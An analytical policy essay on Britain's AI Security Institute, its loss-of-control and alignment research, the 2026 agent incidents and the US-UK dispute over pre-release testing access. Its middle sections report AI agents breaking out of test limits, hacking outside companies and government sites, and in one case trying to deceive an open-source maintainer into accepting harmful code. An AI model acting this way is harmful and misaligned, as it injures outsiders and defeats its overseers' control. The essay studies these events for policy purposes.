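Security agencies mostly deal with people who mean harm, and try to learn who they are, what they want and what might deter them. With loss of control, the danger comes from a company's own system, so there is no foreign message to intercept or gang to arrest, and the government may see the company as a national asset. The best reason for involving defence scientists in biological tests is their secret knowledge of weapons, but that knowledge doesn't help predict whether a model will follow its instructions.

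Politicians can still describe loss of control in the language of security. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions in the Commons after that warning and acknowledged "risks to national security". That phrase covers almost any serious danger and doesn't specify which agency should deal with it.

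There is also a reasonable argument for treating loss of control as security work. Banks and intelligence agencies assume that a trusted employee may one day turn against them, so they limit what each person can reach and keep records of what people do. An AI agent inside a company's network poses a similar problem, since nobody can be sure how it will use its access. Security bodies also have long experience of containing dangerous material and planning for unlikely disasters. Australia's cyber agency, part of the country's signals intelligence service, has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. The paper *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) lists systems that evade human control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and bases its plan for handling incidents on practice in other sectors where security is critical.

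The comparison between AI models and disloyal employees is limited. An employer can check an employee's history and have them prosecuted afterwards. An employee is also a single person, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Security bodies also miss human insiders. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the US Army's main biodefence laboratory employed the attacker for years.

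Security agencies are probably better suited to responding to a loss of control than to preventing one. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company needs much the same help as it would after any other break-in. Prevention depends on how developers train and test their models, which most security agencies know little about.

### What AISI kept

After the renaming, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plans in *Our Research Agenda*. The agenda gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or pose threats to national security". The "or" lets AISI study a danger that has no enemy behind it. Autonomous systems are one of the agenda's six risk areas, and AISI also had separate teams for control (limiting what a misbehaving model can do) and alignment (making a model's aims match what people want).

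The autonomy team took its methods from safety engineering. In fault tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use, the analyst starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis, the analyst treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for instructions that were wrong, late or missing. Both methods were designed for unintended machine failures, so they suit loss-of-control risk better than most methods an intelligence agency could offer.

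AISI then divides each dangerous ability into smaller ones and tests them separately in simulated websites and networks. Its benchmark for self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself across the internet without help, had 50 tasks when AISI published the agenda. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025, according to AISI's *Trends Report*. A model that can do many of the steps in a simplified setting may still fail to combine them in the real world, where companies check who is renting their computers. The tests measure whether a model can copy itself and provide little evidence about whether it would try. AISI planned separate tests of models' inclinations, including self-preservation.

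In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described research on why models sometimes act against their users' intentions. The same month it reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

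AISI was also more open about loss of control than about weapons. The agenda covers autonomy, control and alignment at length but omits the details of AISI's dual-use science work. The security mandate seems to have added little secrecy to loss-of-control work, probably because foreign spies and terrorists have less to gain from it.

### Alignment research and the Alignment Project

AISI's alignment work is even further from ordinary security work. The team concentrated on honesty because a deceptive system could hide its other flaws. It looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that some claim about a model must be true if its training has converged, meaning that further training would no longer change the result. These proofs don't show that training has converged, so researchers also need experiments to show that real training gets close enough.

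One example is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it, so that honesty wins even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone. A known mathematical problem is that a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument whose flaw would take an honest debater exponentially longer to find. AISI was optimistic about solving this, though it expected the solution to need strict assumptions. It also acknowledged that an honest system can still be wrong, and that some methods would keep a model honest only on average, which isn't good enough where one false answer could be disastrous.

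In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the British government launched the Alignment Project with £15 million to pay for outside research of this kind. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder), Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered computing power. In February 2026 Microsoft joined, as did OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. That brought the fund to about £27 million, and AISI announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

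The fund is less than half of what AISI receives in a year, but alignment theory is cheap compared with testing frontier models, and few governments pay for any. The bigger concern is that Anthropic and OpenAI help finance the fund while AISI tests their models, which makes AISI more dependent on the companies' goodwill. Still, a government that had lost interest in loss of control wouldn't have started such a fund, and the word "Security" in AISI's name doesn't seem to have helped or hindered it.

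### The American omission

The American institute had put misuse first while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, noted in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that the American institute's draft guidance dealt with malicious actors, and asked for later guidance on accidents and misalignment. A Senate proposal on extreme AI risks had a similar focus. MIRI's *Romney Framework comments* (2024) praised the proposal but asked for it to cover the difficulty of controlling AI systems.

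President Biden's two main AI documents included loss of control, one as evading human control and the other as "system autonomy". Official texts under Trump treated it unevenly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left it off his June 2025 list, the AI Action Plan a month later supported research on control because the armed forces need predictable AI, and Executive Order 14409 set a threshold only for hacking. The security framing therefore doesn't explain the gap very well. Biden's memorandum was also a national security document, and the misuse guidance came from an institute with "Safety" in its name.

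The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged center, "CAISI+", that would treat extreme AI risks as both national security and public safety matters. The government had not built anything like it when the incidents began.

### The incidents of 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gives a timeline of the OpenAI case, which became the best known. Agents began to escape their limits inside the company in May and became very active online in June. In July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for much of the industry. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and in late August an investigation by the testing nonprofit METR helped show that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the 2025 book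 of the same name, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they had reason to stress the worst details. But the long gap between the first escapes and the disclosure doesn't depend on their interpretation.

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour inquiry by the company Asymmetric Security into reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and others between March and September. The investigators used only public data and found that agents had got into some staging environments, which are systems for testing software before release, and had probed the websites of American health and financial agencies. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research questions about public health. Some records were gone, so the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

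AISI had its own incident during its July test of hacking with live internet access. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and that the test rules were permissive. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to deceive the real maintainer of an open-source project into accepting harmful code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

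Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

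| Developer of the model | Who was affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and other companies | OpenAI in late July, with more from METR in August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | People and organisations outside AISI's July test | AISI on 4 August |
| Anthropic | Outside systems, in four incidents | Anthropic, between 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed it in August |
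| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI | Australian government and other websites | Asymmetric Security published its findings on 1 October |

The Anthropic cases were partly the result of badly set up tests, which led agents to do what testers had asked in the wrong place. Bad setup doesn't adequately explain why one agent chose to deceive a stranger, or why others moved from looking up health statistics to probing government websites. None of the cases involved anything close to a system that people can't shut down, but they show that capable agents can harm outsiders without anyone intending it.

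Several of the incidents also arose from hacking tests, the kind of work that security mandates protect best. Testing for misuse had become a cause of loss of control, much as American biodefence created new risks by training more people to handle dangerous biological agents.

### What governments could require

Companies had no legal duty to report these incidents to anyone in Britain. A UK Parliament letter about the Hugging Face attack contained questions for ministers about what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the missing reporting duty, too few controls on how companies used models internally before release, and the lack of a government power to halt a deployment. The committee wanted developers to have a legal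 duty to prevent harm. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. The incidents made its position harder, since it needs the cooperation of the companies whose failures it may have to describe.

The US federal government had no reporting law either. California requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to state officials, but it counts loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in these incidents. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They said companies had not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models, and asked for mandatory independent audits. They too cited national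 security, but as a reason for binding rules on American companies.

The administration relied instead on its voluntary pact with the companies and on the incident guidance that CAISSI and the NSA issued in October. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, bipartisan bills raised the possibility that the government could shut down dangerous systems. The White House had not asked for that power.

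In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department had used a rule about foreigners to force Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours because people might misuse them. It is not known to have restricted any model because of the break-ins that followed, although these had actual victims. Officials may have thought the companies were already fixing the problem, and export controls would have been an odd tool for it. But one would expect this contrast from a government whose emergency powers are mostly designed for foreign enemies.

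### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. Neither the UK nor the US government is known to have ordered or requested the September pause.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. These are substantial measures, and eleven days without frontier training must have been expensive. But OpenAI decided when the danger was over, and outsiders have to rely largely on its own description of the changes.

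The episode also exposed a weakness in pre-deployment evaluation. Some of OpenAI's agents caused trouble while the company was still training or testing models, before any government tester would normally have seen a finished version. AISI took up part of this problem in October, when it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). Companies are free to ignore the guidance.

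### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks. He asked them to publish it, and they did so the next day, as he spoke to a committee of senior MPs.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes De Zoete and Burnikell's main judgements. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, if nothing changed, AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems that improve themselves without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The two also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

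AISI's research agenda had already made the last of these points, that nobody knew a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards. The directors had become more worried about how soon this would matter. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), part of their evidence was that the length of hacking task models can complete alone was growing at an accelerating rate. This is good evidence of rapid progress but only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because a model could become an excellent hacker and still need people to decide which experiments to run. Companies' observations from using AI in their own research would be more direct evidence, but AISI has no legal right to them.

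The letter had an effect, or at least came when Prime Minister Burnham wanted to act. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham thought AI had assisted it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement. The announcement also mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for work on loss of control.

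Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a duty to report incidents or a power to halt a model, two of the gaps the Commons committee had identified twelve days earlier.

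## 2025 to 2026: cooperation between governments and the dispute over British access

Governments that test AI models have had an international network since 2024, and Britain now coordinates it. The network kept meeting after 2025, but the United States took a much smaller part in its joint tests. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. It dropped the request the next month. Over the same period, the American government still pursued some international cooperation and began talking with China about AI incidents.

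### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The United States was the first chair.

The network's joint tests were more modest than the British and American tests of Claude and o1 that autumn. In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They measured its general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make things up when answering from a text. None of this was secret, so the institutes could compare their methods freely.

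Singapore's institute led the second exercise, in February 2025. The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that the strength of a model's safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders both varied with the language. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking.

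The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include nine of the ten members, all but the United States. In February 2025 the American institute had just lost its director and was expecting to lose staff, which could explain the first absence. By July it had a new name and a list of tasks from Lutnick that included opposing foreign regulation but not joint testing with allies, so the second absence looks more like a matter of priorities.

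The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, also reported that the British institute had become coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, though Canada, Japan and Singapore had kept it. A neutral name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The new name is also accurate, since the joint exercises had been about measurement methods from the start.

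The network went on to produce practical guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out where members agreed before the India summit of February 2026. In July they met in Seoul and released their first document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, which still lists the United States as a member. Being listed is little evidence of how much work a member does. Some technical cooperation doesn't depend on meetings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, as do evaluators in the United States.

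Britain and the United States, the two original partners, also signed a separate technology agreement in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It promised closer work between AISI and CAISI, including staff exchanges. The agreement wasn't legally binding, and in December the US suspended it over trade disputes unrelated to AI testing. The institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. Their working relationship therefore survived the dispute between their governments, at least for testing Chinese models.

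### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

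Britain's refusal is one of the few cases in which a government openly cited security as a reason for not joining a wider agreement. Kyle renamed AISI three days later, which was consistent with that reason. Critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington, but the government denied this.

A year later both governments endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, as did China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration contained only voluntary commitments, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing therefore required very little of the United States and was not evidence that its position had changed since Paris.

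### Members with other mandates

The United States retreated from joint testing, but other members with security mandates did not, and members that kept a broad safety mandate did not do less. This suggests that the security framing did not cause the American retreat and that governments were not all losing interest in cooperation.

| Member | Mandate after early 2025 | Listed in both 2025 exercises | Legal power to demand access to a model |
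|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Security | Yes, led the hacking tests | No |
| United States | Security, standards and competition | No | No |
| France | Evaluation and security | Yes | Through the EU |
| Canada | Safety | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Safety | Yes, led both | No |
| European Union | Broad, including fundamental rights | Yes | Yes |

Canada's AI Safety Institute is the closest equivalent to the one Britain might have kept. It opened in November 2024 inside a civilian ministry and has not changed its name. Its abbreviation, CAISI, is the same as that of the US center. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives its budget as CA$50 million over five years, an average of CA$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual funding. The Canadian institute took part in the joint exercises and was a partner in Britain's Alignment Project. Canada's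 politics had moved in the same direction as Britain's, and its AI minister said in June 2025 that the country would put less emphasis on regulation, but the institute still worked with others.

France fits less well with the view that the security framing is to blame. It created its institute on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle's speech, and the French prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps to run it. The secretariat's role links the institute to national security, though the name alone does not, because the French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. France nonetheless hosted the Paris summit, signed its statement and joined the tests.

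The United States is the exception among these six. The likelier reasons are a shortage of staff and an administration hostile to multilateral rules, since its security mandate can't explain the difference. Still, the network's exercises were easy to join because they used models anyone could get and didn't require any government to share early access to an American company's best model, the issue behind the 2026 dispute.

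### The dispute of September and October 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to vetted American organisations only. On 9 September, following a story in the *Financial Times*, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had not received the model for testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), published the same day, said this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic".

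On 22 September Trump met Burnham at the United Nations in New York. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies".

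A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model.

On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Two days later the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its request to the companies. Butcher (2026) says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the decision restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the reversal as a softening of the American position on international safety work.

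Narayan confirmed the news on 12 October (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He partly credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

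Access seems to have returned in practice. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate reports about what had gone wrong in AISI's July hacking test, and in November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

### What each company did

AISI certainly didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release, but the phrase "declined to submit", used in some headlines, implies that Anthropic had a choice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. There are at least three possible explanations.

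In August AISI had published embarrassing findings about an earlier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with it. The findings may have annoyed Anthropic, but it never connected them to the dispute over access. A grudge also seems unlikely because Anthropic coordinated its own report with AISI's in October.

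The American government may already have made its request. Butcher says that it did, and that the request prompted the restriction on Mythos 5.1. The senior official's remark that US review came first for "every new frontier model" also suggests that it did. But Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so if a general policy existed by then, nobody had applied it to OpenAI.

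The restriction may instead have come from Anthropic's July settlement with the Commerce Department, which allowed Mythos 5 to go only to approved American organisations. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". This seems the most likely explanation because it accounts for why OpenAI's model reached AISI and Anthropic's didn't, though it doesn't fully explain why AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 in July.

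There is less evidence about the 22 September models. Kelly (2026) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month when it launched Opus 5.5, but the company hadn't confirmed this. No report establishes that OpenAI withheld anything. AISI could at least study these models once they were on sale, unlike Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could buy.

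Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the *Telegraph*'s. But AISI had no access to Anthropic's most capable model for more than five weeks.

### Was the American reason a good one?

A government that gets a powerful hacking model a few weeks before others can use it to find and fix flaws in its own networks. That advantage shrinks if other countries get the model at the same time and one of them leaks it or uses it for spying. AISI shares findings with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, and a cautious American official might see little difference between a British safety tester and a British intelligence agency. AISI's closer ties to the security services could have made that worry worse. But no American official has said so, and no one publicly cited the July test in which AISI lost control of its agents.

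However, AISI had tested American models for more than two years with no known leaks. Theft from the companies themselves may be a greater risk. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told Butcher that AI companies don't have security that would stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models". If that's right, keeping a model from an ally's testers does little to protect it.

The United States also stood to lose from a later start, because AISI had repeatedly found flaws in American companies' safeguards that the companies then repaired. Starting later would have meant fewer repairs before launch. In June, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, had already warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that restrictions on advanced models were harming American cybersecurity. He wanted a strategy that would keep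 allies' support and preserve trust in American AI. Ferren was responding to the summer's restrictions, but his argument applies even better to the request about AISI, because AISI's work directly benefited American companies.

The official's phrase about American companies suggests a simpler motive than secrecy. The administration seems to have thought that the United States should get access to American products first. That argument is as much about ownership as about danger, and a government that called the subject "safety" could make it just as easily.

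### A legal right to test

In the autumn dispute, AISI's access depended on the White House's goodwill, although most discussion of its dependence on goodwill concerns the companies. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to stop working with AISI, and OpenAI had given it a model rated "Critical" for hacking only weeks earlier. A private request from Washington was apparently enough to put that cooperation in doubt until a minister's lobbying restored it. AISI's technical reputation may have helped Narayan make his case, but it gave him no enforceable right to access.

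Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. If Britain had had a law in September requiring any company selling a frontier model there to give AISI two weeks with it before launch, Anthropic could have told the White House that agreeing to its request about a model such as Opus 5.5 would break British law. The request had no legal force, so the White House would have had to drop it or issue a binding order and defend it. A statutory right would be most useful when, as here, a company is willing to cooperate and needs a reason to refuse someone else. It would also help AISI publish bad results and help ministers keep testing separate from their deals with the companies.

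The law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because a duty attached to British sales would not have covered a model that Anthropic wasn't offering in Britain. The clause ministers proposed in October, on inspecting AI companies anywhere in the world, might in theory apply more widely. But if the US government used export controls to forbid the transfer, as it did in June, an American company would almost certainly comply and, if necessary, leave the British market.

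Compelling companies to give access could also make that access worse. AISI's best tests depend on help that companies give voluntarily, such as models with the safeguards turned off and engineers to answer questions. A law can require a company to provide a login but can't easily make it cooperate beyond that. This drawback matters, though perhaps less than it did before September, when voluntary access still looked secure.

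The EU offers a partial test of the idea. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect only in August 2026, and they cover models on the European market, so they have the same gap as the imagined British law. The EU's market is also several times larger than Britain's, so a threat to exclude a company is more credible.

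AISI could instead try to reduce its need for early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help build up Britain's private testing firms and set the standards they must meet to assess AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body could then certify the firms. They also want AISI to work on verification, meaning ways to check what an AI developer is doing, and on tools for identifying and tracing AI agents. These are sensible proposals, but Britain would not learn from them what an unreleased American model can do.

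### Washington and Beijing

In the same month as the request about AISI, the United States agreed to closer contact with China. Axios reported in September 2026 that a summit between the two countries had led to a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel could be valuable if, for example, an agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network, which was no longer far-fetched after that summer's break-ins. Without a quick explanation, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government.

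Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements after the talks included that agreement.

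In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing, though it covered only a single decision. The understanding Bessent described covers far more but has no agreed text, so neither side could show that the other had broken it.

The incident channel may be more useful than the promises, but only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The incident channel can fail in the same way when one side is angry, even if it was set up while relations were calm.

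Washington's decision to open a line to its main rival was compatible with holding models back from a close ally, because the two decisions involved different things. Letting another country test an unreleased model means handing over something valuable, and a government will do that only for people it trusts. Agreeing to report an accident, or to keep a person in charge of a weapon, does not require handing over anything comparable. Each side needs only to believe that it would be worse off without the agreement.

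The security framing therefore discourages governments from sharing hacking and weapons results beyond their allies, because a rival could use the abilities those results describe. But it can encourage cooperation on loss of control, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a system that ignores its operators, and calling the danger a security matter brings it to the attention of leaders who might otherwise leave it to technical officials. Cold War governments similarly set up hotlines while keeping their weapons designs secret. The framing also gives each side a reason to suspect that the other's proposals are meant to slow it down, and the American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen are not yet specific enough to test that suspicion.

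### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants a wider agreement, and told the United Nations in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, he named the proposal the "Manchester Compact" and gave it four subjects: human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

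The G20 differs greatly from the network of institutes. It includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, so an agreement there could cover the two countries that build nearly all frontier models. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders sign, so its texts are usually cautious.

Human oversight should be the easiest subject, because Trump and Xi have both endorsed it in general terms. Independent checks will be much harder. Trump has said that American developers should largely police themselves, and his administration's review of new models is secret. China would have to let outsiders examine its companies or accept a verification method that doesn't yet exist. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker" on such technical questions, since it belongs to neither AI superpower. Taylor describes it as a way for Britain to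 stay in touch with both. But AISI's reliance on American companies, which the White House revealed in September, would give Chinese officials an obvious reason to doubt its neutrality.

The plan also has the drawback that Burnham would be asking other governments to accept independent checks on frontier AI before any British law required them. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.
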